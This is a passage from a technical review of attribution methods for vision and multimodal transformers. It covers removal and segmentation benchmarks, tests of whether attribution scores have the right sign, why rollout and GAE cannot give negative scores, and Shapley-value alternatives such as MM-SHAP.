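Kang and colleagues designed vStream to compute attributions as quickly as the model writes. It divides the image into 16 to 128 regions and predicts how much the log-probability of a reasoning step would fall if the model could not attend to a region. The prediction is a weighted sum of the step's average attention to the region in each head. To learn the weights, they blocked random sets of regions in 2,000 examples and measured the actual changes. Training takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU and must be repeated for each model.

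The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The correlation is between the predicted and actual effects of blocking regions.

| Method | Rank correlation | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 0.024 |

vStream was about as accurate as AttnLRP and more than 100 times as fast. Averaged over four models, rollout's correlation was only 0.41. The large gap between raw attention and vStream suggests that attention contains useful information about the effect of a region, but that a plain average over the heads loses much of it.

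Because the scores arrive during reasoning, they might give early warning of a mistake. Relevance moved between regions more in chains that led to wrong answers than in successful ones. Kang and colleagues used this to predict failure after 30% of the reasoning, with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they trained vStream only on correctly answered examples. In chains that went wrong, its predictions became less accurate after about 20% of the reasoning, so its maps are less reliable in the chains a user would most want to check.

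## Testing a map by removing tokens

Kang and colleagues judged vStream by how well its scores predicted the effect of blocking a region of the image. Most tests of relevance maps are less demanding. They remove tokens in the order the map ranks them and measure how quickly the model's accuracy falls.

### The tests

The positive perturbation test removes the most relevant tokens first, so accuracy should fall fast if the map is good. The negative test removes the least relevant first, and accuracy should then hold until few tokens are left. Each test plots accuracy against the share of the input removed, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it. A good map has a small area in the positive test and a large one in the negative test. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) subtracts the positive area from the negative one to get a single score.

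In the four-token model, the score is 0.5 and the true contributions are +1.0 for P, 0 for S and −0.5 for N. If a map assigns these contributions as relevance values, the positive test removes P, S and N in that order. If removal means setting a token's starting number to 0, the score changes from 0.5 to −0.5, stays at −0.5, then rises to 0. The negative test removes N, S and P in that order, and the score rises from 0.5 to 1.0, stays at 1.0, then falls to 0. It rises at first because N was lowering the caption's score.

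Segmentation tests use the heatmap to predict the object's outline and compare that prediction with the true outline, without changing the input. A cut-off score divides the map into object and background. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true object regions, divided by the total area they cover. The mean IoU over a dataset is called mIoU. Average precision uses the scores themselves, so it needs no cut-off. The pointing game is cruder and checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

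### Results from 2020 and 2021

Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer Attribution on ViT-Base with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. For segmentation, they used 4,276 images with known outlines. They later repeated the removal tests with GAE. The table also includes Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights a layer's features by their gradients. Here it is applied to the last attention layer. All maps explain the predicted class.

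| Map | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 | not tested |

Transformer Attribution beat rollout on all three measures, though by only one point in the negative test. Its largest lead, 6.5 points of mIoU, depends on a cut-off at each map's mean value. In average precision, which has no cut-off, the lead was 86.03 to 84.76.

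Computing the maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one improved Transformer Attribution's scores to 16.04 in the positive test and 55.04 in the negative test. Rollout cannot improve this way because it produces the same map for every class.

The ablation, in which Chefer and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, is more informative than the ranking. The last layer alone, with gradients and relevance but no multiplication across layers, reached an mIoU of 59.93 and scored 18.01 and 52.43 in the removal tests. Multiplying across all 12 layers, the hardest step to justify, therefore improved mIoU by only about two points and each removal test by one or two. A single layer near the input did much worse, with an mIoU of 39.06. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients.

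For models that read images and text, Chefer and colleagues took 10,000 questions about photographs and removed tokens from one modality at a time.

| Test | GAE | Transformer Attribution | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image, positive | 51.10 | 52.75 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, image, negative | 63.24 | 61.46 | 58.64 |
| LXMERT, text, positive | 21.61 | 21.68 | 39.29 |
| LXMERT, text, negative | 48.70 | 48.24 | 32.05 |
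| VisualBERT, image, positive | 49.90 | 49.39 | 58.41 |
| VisualBERT, image, negative | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.44 |
| VisualBERT, text, positive | 31.66 | 33.91 | 40.77 |
| VisualBERT, text, negative | 52.79 | 49.68 | 40.93 |

GAE clearly beat Transformer Attribution on LXMERT's image tokens and on VisualBERT's text. The two nearly tied on LXMERT's text, and GAE did slightly worse in the positive test on VisualBERT's images. The LXMERT image result is weaker evidence for GAE than it looks, because Transformer Attribution has no rule for co-attention. Chefer and colleagues had to improvise one, which uses only the last co-attention layer.

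The image scores are also close together because these models answer many questions correctly from the wording alone. Even with every image token removed, accuracy can't fall very far, whichever map is being tested.

On DETR, GAE scored highest, but none of the methods traced objects well. Its average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. For this test, Chefer and colleagues lowered the overlap (IoU) a mask needs to count as correct from 0.5 to 0.2, and they left out small objects. They explain that the masks often have holes and that a detector's poor boxes limit any mask made from them. They report that at a stricter threshold, GAE scored two or three times better than chance and the other methods only slightly better.

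### What removal does to the input

A photograph with grey or black holes looks unlike the images the model was trained on. Accuracy may fall because the removed parts contained evidence the model needed, or because the model handles such unfamiliar images poorly, and the accuracy curve looks the same in both cases.

How much this matters depends partly on what replaces the removed pixels. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared two replacements on maps of silicon wafers, which four classifiers had sorted by type of defect. Each score below is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as the test removes the top-ranked pixels, so lower is better.

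| Map | Model | Pixels blurred | Pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | ViT-Tiny | 0.693 | 0.221 |
| Grad-CAM | Swin-Tiny | 0.700 | 0.440 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet18 with attention | 0.559 | 0.486 |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet121 | 0.681 | 0.544 |

Rollout was by far the best method when removed pixels were set to zero and almost the worst when they were blurred. On a wafer map, zero means background, so setting a pixel to zero erases a defect, while blurring can leave enough of a small cluster for the classifier to recognise. This is a good reason to use zero fill on wafer maps. Photographs have no such neutral value, because a black square is also image content.

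The same study tried RISE, which covers random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. With zero fill, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four wafer models, better than any of the maps in the table. This may be partly because RISE also sets pixels to zero, so it measures nearly the same thing as the test. But on photographs of manufactured objects, RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM for all three models that used Grad-CAM.

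Removing tokens one after another also ignores how they work together. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare this to judging a couple's contributions to having a child by imagining each parent absent. Without the father there is no child, so he gets all the credit, but the same reasoning gives all the credit to the mother. They would instead check whether a map's scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on a chosen baseline, such as a black image. This avoids damaged inputs, but scores can add up to the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the tokens, as the absolute-size rule of Bach and colleagues showed. The check also can't assess GAE, because GAE's scores have no fixed total.

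Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report in *HiLRP* that modern vision transformers often keep their prediction when an important region is removed. One common measure, faithfulness correlation, compares the scores of small sets of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are altered. This measure was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method for which they could compute it.

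*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark by a related team, also found that this measure barely separated the methods. Each set in that benchmark contained 224 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels, less than half a percent. A change that small would rarely affect a good classifier, and the paper limits its conclusion to this setting.

### Outlines are not reasons

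A map scores well on segmentation tests if it covers the object, whether or not the model used all of it. When Chefer and colleagues introduced their method, they acknowledged that it is unclear whether a good map should contain the whole object or only the few places that determined the label. They chose to report results on the benchmarks the field already accepted.

A map can locate a defect well but, by the removal test, be a poor guide to what the model relied on. In the inspection study's photographs of defective objects, ViT-Tiny with rollout had the worst removal score of the four models (0.770) but the best overlap with the true defects, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the others.

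The pointing game has a further weakness, because objects in photographs are usually large and near the centre. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, any point in a box around the object counted as a hit, and a random point hit 61% of the time. On ViT-B/16, rollout hit 64% of the time, AttnLRP 83% and Grad-CAM 93%. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, Grad-CAM hit 100% of the time, but only 51% of its total score fell inside the object's exact outline. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues tested a blob in the centre of the frame that was the same for every image. It reached the top of the pointing game's range and beat most real methods in average precision.

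They also found LRP maps whose total relevance had fallen to zero inside the network. These maps no longer divided up the prediction, but their highest point was still on the object.

### Ties and signs

The clamp gives many tokens a relevance of exactly zero, so the result of a removal test can depend on which of these tied tokens it removes first. In the four-token model, GAE gives both N and S zero. If the negative test removes N first, the model's scores after each removal are 1.0, 1.0 and 0, which average 0.67. If it removes S first, the scores are 0.5, 1.0 and 0, which average 0.5.

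In a real test, the result depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. If it keeps tied patches in their original order, it removes them starting at the top left corner of the image, which is often background. That would make a map look better than it is in the negative test. Breaking ties at random and averaging several runs would be fairer.

A more basic limitation is that removal tests use only the ranking of the tokens, and a ranking has no zero point. If a map adds 2 to each true contribution, P gets 3, S gets 2 and N gets 1.5. The mismatching word then appears to have strongly supported the caption, but the order of the tokens is unchanged, so every removal test gives this map the same result as the true contributions. A removal test can penalise a map for ranking an opposing token too high, but it cannot show whether that token's score should be positive or negative.

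Measuring accuracy makes the sign of a token's contribution even harder to see. If the model's answer is already correct, removing a token that counted against that answer makes the model more confident but leaves accuracy unchanged.

Some evaluations discard the sign of each score before comparing methods, so they can't show any benefit from getting the sign right. The benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?* takes the absolute value of every map so that all methods share one scale. If a signed method gives N a score of −0.5, that score becomes 0.5, and N ranks above S as though N had supported the prediction.

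### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for the sign. It takes the token with the largest score in absolute value, x*, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

If the score of x* is positive, ΔC should be positive too, because removing a supporting token lowers confidence. If the two have opposite signs, the example counts as a violation. To limit the effect of unnatural inputs, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing each token: cutting it out of the sequence, setting all attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token (for an image region, a vector of zeros).

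The table shows the results for VisualBERT and LXMERT answering questions about images. Norm-weighted attention comes from Kobayashi and colleagues. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. The last column gives the results of a positive removal test.

| Method | Share of violations | Removal AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.501 | 0.560 |
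| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.581 |
| Partial LRP | 0.461 | 0.471 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.477 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.533 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.423 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.551 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.538 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.265 | 0.458 |
| GAE | 0.212 | 0.451 |

For raw attention and rollout, the top-ranked token lowered the model's confidence in more than 40% of examples, barely better than for random scores. GAE did best, but its top-ranked token still lowered confidence in about 20% of examples.

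The two columns often rank the methods differently. Partial LRP had one of the better removal scores, although its violation rate was close to chance. Attention × gradient had a poor removal score but far fewer violations. Liu and colleagues also grouped LXMERT's examples by how often they violated the test, and four standard measures gave almost the same scores to every group. They attribute this to the measures removing many tokens. The second-ranked token and those below it usually had the right sign, so averaging hid a sign error in the top-ranked token.

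Input × gradient can produce negative scores, but it did no better than random on these transformers. Its violation rate was only 0.121 on simpler networks with one attention layer. Liu and colleagues found that violations generally became more frequent as they added layers.

Liu and colleagues then tested which part of the gradient helps. On one of the image-question datasets, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.40. Multiplying attention by only the gradient's sign lowered the rate to 0.27, by only its size to 0.25, and by the whole gradient to 0.06. On a dataset of news articles, size alone gave 0.07 and sign alone gave 0.18. In these figures, the size matters at least as much as the sign, although Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign.

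GAE's scores are never negative, so it can fail the test only by ranking an opposing token first. The test never examines an opposing token that GAE scores as zero, such as N. In the four-token model, GAE passes because it ranks P first and removing P lowers the model's score. GAE's low violation rate therefore means that the clamp keeps most opposing tokens out of first place, but the map still doesn't show users which tokens those are.

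The test also counts a fall of 0.001 in confidence the same as a fall of 0.5, so some violations may be noise. It still relies on removing tokens, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Later comparisons by other researchers

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) tested GAE on larger image models, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The researchers had an interest in showing that their own rival method did better, but not in how GAE compared with raw attention or rollout. In the table, a higher score means that removing the top-ranked patches hurt the model more. The averages cover the six models on which all five methods ran.

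| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | DeiT3-H | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.5 | 21.2 | 29.0 | 24.2 |
| Rollout | 31.4 | 41.1 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| AttnLRP | 41.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| Raw attention | 39.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| GAE | 51.8 | 40.7 | 64.6 | 48.7 |

GAE had the highest average, which supports the claim that gradients improve attention maps. On EVA2-S, however, it did ten points worse than raw attention and slightly worse than rollout, while AttnLRP did far better than all three. GAE also did worse than raw attention at segmentation on that model, with an average precision of 42.3 compared with 59.0.

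Rollout did worse than raw attention on all six models. On ViT-B, it scored 35.4 against 44.6 for raw attention, although Chefer and colleagues had found the opposite in their positive test on ViT-Base. The two groups used different images and masking procedures, and such details can reverse the ranking of the methods.

Whether combining layers helps also seems to depend on the test. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) reports that existing measures do not reliably distinguish advanced methods from random scores. It proposes SaCo, which divides the pixels into groups and compares the groups in pairs, accounting for the difference in their scores. By this measure, using gradients and combining several layers both clearly improved attention maps, whereas combining layers had added little in the ablation of Transformer Attribution.

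The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 methods and eight models. The methods include rollout and AttnLRP but neither of Chefer and colleagues' methods. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, meaning that small changes to the image barely altered its map. But a map that depends little on the input is also stable, and rollout's peak was hardly more likely than a random point to fall on the object.

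They also checked whether a method that does well in the pointing game on one model does well on another. The average rank correlation between models was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking on every model. It was only 0.17 between a convolutional network and a transformer with a faster, linear form of attention. A published ranking is therefore a weak guide to how the methods would rank on a model that wasn't tested.

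## Why the maps cannot show evidence against a prediction

Rollout, Transformer Attribution and GAE cannot give a token a negative score, however well they rank tokens. This limit comes from the arithmetic of the methods, so it holds for every model, input and target score.

### Non-negative at every step

All three methods start from maps without negative entries. Each uses the identity matrix, and GAE adds two maps of zeros for co-attention.

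Each layer then supplies another matrix with no negative entries. In rollout, this matrix is an average of attention weights, which softmax makes positive. In Transformer Attribution and GAE, gradients can make individual products negative, but the clamp sets the negative products to zero before the average over heads.

The methods combine these matrices by adding and multiplying them. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two entries, so non-negative matrices can only produce non-negative results. GAE's co-attention rule also transposes maps, divides rows by their sums, and subtracts the identity from a self-attention map before normalising it. Transposing a map only moves its entries, and dividing a non-negative row by its sum keeps it non-negative. The subtraction, which is the only one in GAE, can't produce negative entries because the map began as the identity and every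 update has added non-negative values to it.

For the same reason, a later layer cannot lower a score from an earlier layer. In the update R ← R + ĀR, the second term has no negative entries, so each score either stays the same or grows. In the network itself, a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added. Suppose [CLS] holds 0 and a patch P holds 2. In layer 1, [CLS] attends only to P and adds P's value to its own, so [CLS] now holds 2. In layer 2, [CLS] attends to P again, but this head's value matrix multiplies by −1, so [CLS] returns to 0. P's contribution to the final number is 0. GAE gives P a score of 2 in layer 1, but the clamp replaces the −2 in layer 2 with 0, so P's score stays at 2.

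In the half-and-half form of rollout, a token's score can shrink from one layer to the next. Each row must sum to 1, so one token's share falls when other tokens gain, but it can't become negative.

### What a zero can mean

In the four-token model, GAE gave 0 to both the mismatching word N and the empty separator S. A reader who sees only the map can't tell whether either token counted against the caption, or which one did.

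A token can even get zero relevance when it supports the prediction. Suppose we add a fifth token, a matching word M that holds 2, and let N hold −4. In layer 1, S attends 0.5 to N and 0.5 to M, so it becomes 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 2 = −1. Layer 2 is the same as before, and the score is again 0.5.

| Token | True contribution | GAE |
|---|---|---|
| P (patch) | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| M (matching word) | +0.5 | 0 |
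| N (mismatching word) | −1.0 | 0 |
| S (separator) | 0 | 0 |

M gets zero relevance because it reaches [CLS] only through S. By layer 2, S's overall contribution is negative, so the clamp sets it to zero. This discards everything S had collected, including the part that supported the caption.

### Changing the colours

Heatmap software often rescales scores before drawing them, and a blue-white-red scale can make a map look signed. Stretching GAE's scores for the four-token model onto the range from −1 to 1 gives P a score of +1 and both N and S a score of −1, so the separator appears to count against the caption as strongly as the mismatching word does. Subtracting the average instead gives P +0.67 and both N and S −0.33. Because N and S start with equal scores, no formula that uses only a token's score can tell them apart. If every token supported the prediction, either kind of rescaling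 would make the tokens with the weakest support look like evidence against it.

A second backward pass, on the negative of the target score, adds information. It reverses every gradient, so the clamp keeps what it deleted before. In the four-token model, this second map gives P 0, N 0.25 and S 0.5. It shows that something opposed the caption, but it assigns twice as much of the opposition to the separator as to the word that caused it. Subtracting the second map from the first would produce negative numbers but wouldn't correct this error.

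### Shapley values

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) compared GAE with Shapley values to show what a signed score adds. In game theory, a Shapley value is one player's fair share of a payoff earned by a group. Here the players are the input tokens and the payoff is the target score.

Imagine adding the tokens to an empty input one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the score changes as each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With n tokens, this is

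φⱼ = Σ [ |G|! × (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G with j) − v(G) ]

The sum runs over every group G of tokens that doesn't include j, |G| is the number of tokens in the group, and v(G) is the score when only those tokens are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of G come before j. (Parcalabescu and Frank print the formula without a factor of 1/n. Anyone who copies it will get values n times too large, though with the right signs and proportions.)

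Shapley values solve the puzzle that Cui and Fan posed about two parents and their child. The first parent to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the whole child, so averaging over both orders gives each parent half the credit. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) points out that Shapley values also help when two tokens carry the same information. If either token is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both get a removal score of zero, but their Shapley values are equal and positive.

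Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score for the empty one. A token that never changes the score gets zero, and two tokens with the same effect in every group get the same value. A token that lowers the score on average gets a negative value. In the four-token model with attention held fixed, each token has the same effect in every order, so the Shapley values are the true contributions, including the −0.5 for N. In a model where tokens interact, a Shapley value of zero can also mean that a token raised the score in some groups and lowered it equally in others.

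Computing v(G) requires a way to remove tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank replace words with a mask token and set the pixels of image patches to zero. They size the patches so that the image has about as many patches as the caption has tokens, usually 16. [CLS] and [SEP] always receive a value of zero, because these tokens collect information from both the image and the text.

The number of groups doubles with every token, so a typical input of about 40 tokens and patches has more than a trillion groups. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore sample 2p + 1 groups at random, where p is the number of tokens, so 40 tokens need 81 runs of the model. This took about 3 seconds for CLIP on one graphics card. At that speed, running the model on every group would take about 1,300 years.

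### Captions and foils on CLIP

A foil is a caption with one word or phrase changed so that it no longer matches its image. Most of Parcalabescu and Frank's foils come from VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models notice changes in details such as number, action and position. Foils are useful here because we know which word is wrong, and a good explanation of the match between image and text should show that word counting against the match.

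In an appendix, they ran GAE on CLIP for six images, each with its true caption and with a foil or a random caption. The image heatmaps hardly changed for the foils. In the text, the correct word and the foil word had similar relevance, and the map didn't show whether either word raised or lowered the match. The Shapley values did show this. In one example, the word "keyboard" in the foil lowered the score in ALBEF, another image-text model, but raised it in CLIP and LXMERT.

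CLIP still scored the true caption higher, by 30.3 to 29.9. An accuracy test would count this as a success, and GAE would correctly but unhelpfully show "keyboard" as relevant. The Shapley value shows that the wrong word raised the foil's score. The correct sign depends on the comparison, however. "Keyboard" raised CLIP's score compared with a mask token but lowered it by 0.4 points compared with the word it had replaced.

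This evidence is limited because Parcalabescu and Frank only describe what they see in a handful of pictures, chosen partly for being interesting. They don't count how often the Shapley value of a foil word was negative, or measure how much the GAE maps changed.

The stability of the image heatmaps is also weaker evidence against GAE than it seems. CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption, so its attention weights are identical for the caption and the foil. Only the gradients differ, and they depend on the caption's final vector, which may barely change when one word is replaced. A signed map could be just as stable. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves observe that in easy examples, a one-word change made little difference to the pattern of Shapley values. The case against GAE therefore depends on its failure to give the foil word a negative value, which follows from its arithmetic.

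A larger study of the word "no" supports the point for raw attention. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, used 505 images from VALSE, each with a pair of sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the correct sentence higher in 68.6% of cases. About 8% of the heads in its text encoder attended particularly to "no", but they did so equally whether CLIP was right or wrong. For each of these heads, the correlation between the amount of attention and CLIP's margin in favour of the correct sentence was between -0.2 and 0.2.

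CLIP's text encoder processes a sentence without the photograph, so its attention weights can't show whether a token counts for or against a match. "There are no people" fits a photograph of an empty beach and contradicts one of a crowd, but the attention weights are the same in both cases, so rollout would produce the same text map. GAE's gradients do depend on the photograph, but the clamp discards the negative ones.

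Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, argue that scoring words and patches separately is the wrong approach for CLIP. Its similarity score multiplies an image vector by a text vector, so a word's effect depends on what it meets in the image. They give a signed score to every pair of a word and a patch. To isolate the part of the similarity that needs both inputs, they start from

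f(image, caption) − f(black image, caption) − f(image, padding) + f(black image, padding)

where f is the similarity and padding is a caption of empty tokens. They then divide this quantity among the pairs by averaging gradients along a straight path from the empty inputs to the real ones. The scores add up to the full similarity only if the three comparisons with an empty input are close to zero.

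Using these scores, Moeller and colleagues find that CLIP models match objects in the caption to objects in the image and penalise mismatches. The models match some kinds of object much better than others.

### Replies to the criticism

One defence of the clamp is that it suits Chefer and colleagues' purpose. They wanted maps that separate the evidence for one class from that for another, and they judged the maps partly by how well they outlined objects. A user who wants to see which tokens support "cat" doesn't need negative numbers. GAE's low rate of faithfulness violations also suggests that its top-ranked token usually supports the prediction.

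*IECLA* (2026), which studies how parts of a photograph contribute to its emotional effect, found a similar result. Heatmap methods could compete at locating the regions that people had marked as important, but their "nonnegative outputs cannot represent opposing evidence". The paper therefore excludes these methods when scoring whether a contribution has the right sign. This is fairer than converting every method's output to absolute values, and it makes clear that heatmaps cannot show negative contributions.

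The defence fails when a user wants to know why a model gave a caption a low score or gave two answers similar scores, because the user then needs to see the opposing evidence. The clamp is also optional. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) keeps the negative gradients to find mismatched words.

Another reply is that MM-SHAP discards the sign too. The name refers to a score for how much a model uses each modality, and Parcalabescu and Frank compute it from absolute values:

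T-SHAP = Σ|φ| over text tokens / Σ|φ| over all tokens

In the four-token model, the text share is 0.5 / (1.0 + 0.5), or one third, and it would be the same if N had supported the caption. On VALSE, CLIP's average text share was 50.7% for true captions and 50.3% for foils, so the text share can't detect a foil any better than GAE can. Parcalabescu and Frank chose absolute values because the model also uses words that lower the score. Their method still gives each token a sign and drops it only in the summary, whereas GAE never computes one.

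In 2020, Chefer and colleagues objected that Shapley methods need a lot of computation and are often less accurate than other methods. They didn't test Shapley methods on transformers, but the concern is reasonable. With 81 runs for 40 tokens, there are only about two runs per token, so chance can decide the sign of a weak contribution. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many runs for the examples they display. They argue that the smaller number is enough for averages over a dataset because the errors cancel. Errors do cancel in signed values, but not in absolute values, where errors of −0.01 and +0.01 both become 0.01, so a modality that contributed nothing would still appear to have a share.

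Shapley values also have the main problem of removal tests, which is that the model may handle the altered inputs badly. Most of the sampled inputs pair a caption full of mask tokens with a picture full of black squares. The values depend on the model's behaviour on those inputs as well as on the original one, so a different way of masking could change the sign of a token's value.

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

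Shapley values don't have to include negative values, and attention flow is an example. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values for any payoff unless every token receives the same attention. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But each position always gives out a total of 1, so every position adds the same amount to the payoff, however much attention it receives. They report that the same argument rules out rollout.

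Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that attention flows are Shapley values. The players are the tokens of one layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow when only its members can carry flow. They argued that blocking one token removes exactly its own flow and leaves the others unchanged. A token would then add the same amount to every group it joins, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

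This payoff explains why the values are never negative. Opening another route through a network of pipes can't reduce the total flow. Each value is an average of changes in flow that are zero or positive, so it can't be negative either. In MM-SHAP, the payoff is the model's score, which can fall when a token is added, so a token's value can be negative.

The payoff also depends little on the prediction. In the four-token model, changing N from −1 to +1 triples the score from 0.5 to 1.5 but leaves every attention weight, and so every flow, unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe total flow as reflecting the model's confidence but not whether the model is correct. In this example, it does not reflect confidence either.

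*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) identified a gap in the proof. Two tokens in the same layer may have to share the capacity of a later connection. In the four-token model with half-and-half weights, flow from both N and S must pass through the connection from S's position to [CLS], which has a capacity of 0.25. Either token can send 0.25 alone, but together they can also send only 0.25. Their Shapley values should therefore be 0.125 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may send the full 0.25 through one and nothing through the other.

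Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema had done, and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value by definition, a result Metzger and colleagues call trivial. N and S get 0.25 each, but their joint payoff is 0.5, twice what the network can carry.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that a network often has many maximum flows, which would give the same token different scores. They add a penalty that grows as a flow approaches its limits, which leaves exactly one solution. For N and S, that would be an even split. They also replace the attention weights with other capacities, including GAE's clamped product of attention and gradient, so the flow depends on the chosen class. But a capacity can't be negative. In the four-token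 model, the clamp sets the capacity between S and [CLS] to zero, and N's flow drops to zero.

### MM-SHAP on models that write text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extend the method to models that generate their answers. Each input token has one Shapley value for every output token. Since some predictions are much more confident than others, they divide each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token, which gives ratios between −1 and 1. They average these ratios over the whole answer before taking absolute values to compute the text share.

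The table shows the average text share, in percent, on 100 questions from the VQA dataset. The models either answered directly, explained an answer they had already given, or reasoned before answering.

| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 |

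All four models relied mostly on text when answering. They used the image more when explaining, but the change was large only in the two models built on the language model Mistral-7B. Because the shares are unsigned, they don't show whether the image supported or opposed the answers. Similar shares could come from a model that ignored the image or from one whose visual evidence was too weak to change its answer.

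The order of the steps matters, as it did for the clamp. If an image patch has a ratio of +0.1 for one generated word and −0.1 for the next, the average is 0 and the patch adds nothing to the text and image shares. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) takes absolute values before summing over the generated words, so both values count for a sound with the same pattern. Shares from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

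A companion measure, CC-SHAP, keeps the sign of each contribution. It calculates the cosine between the input contributions to an answer and those to the model's explanation of it. On the VQA questions, the cosine was 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3 and −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, meaning that the second model used its input in unrelated ways when answering and explaining. Two lists of non-negative scores can't have a negative cosine, so GAE could never show that a model used the input in opposite ways for an answer and its explanation.

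CC-SHAP took about 7 minutes per example on a 48 GB graphics card, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models, so Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples from each dataset. Other researchers have still applied Shapley values to longer inputs. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) scores video frames, questions and answer options, and *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) scores sound and lip movements in speech recognition.

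Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, criticise both the missing sign and the cost. They study models that answer from habit, for example by calling a green banana yellow. An unsigned share can't separate a patch that pushes the model towards the habitual answer from one that pushes it away. Their payoff is

v(G) = KL(text only ‖ nothing) − KL(text only ‖ G)

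where KL measures how far one set of answer probabilities is from another. "Text only" stands for the model's answer without the image, "nothing" for its answer with every token masked, and G for its answer with only the tokens in G. A positive value means that a token moves the answer towards what the model would have said without looking.

Suppose the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, 0.5 with everything masked and 0.2 with the full input, and the rest goes to "green". The distance from the text-only prediction is 0.37 with everything masked and 1.15 with the full input, so the tokens' values add up to −0.78. The total is negative because the input as a whole moved the model away from "yellow", its habitual answer. The sign describes movement relative to that habitual answer, not a change in the logit of the chosen answer, so a negative value here doesn't mean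 that a token opposed "green".

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the token values into one score per answer, called LPB, which is the average value of the text tokens minus an amount for image tokens that push away from the habitual answer. They tested nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, a benchmark for this kind of error. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. Part of this relationship is built in, because if the habitual answer is usually wrong in such a benchmark, an answer close to it will usually be wrong too.

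To reduce the computation, they trained a small network to predict the Shapley values from the model's internal vectors. An explanation takes two runs of the model and one of the small network, and is 187 times as fast as KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values from thousands of runs. The predicted values can be positive or negative, but the network learned from noisy estimates obtained by sampling.

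## What happens when the negative values are kept

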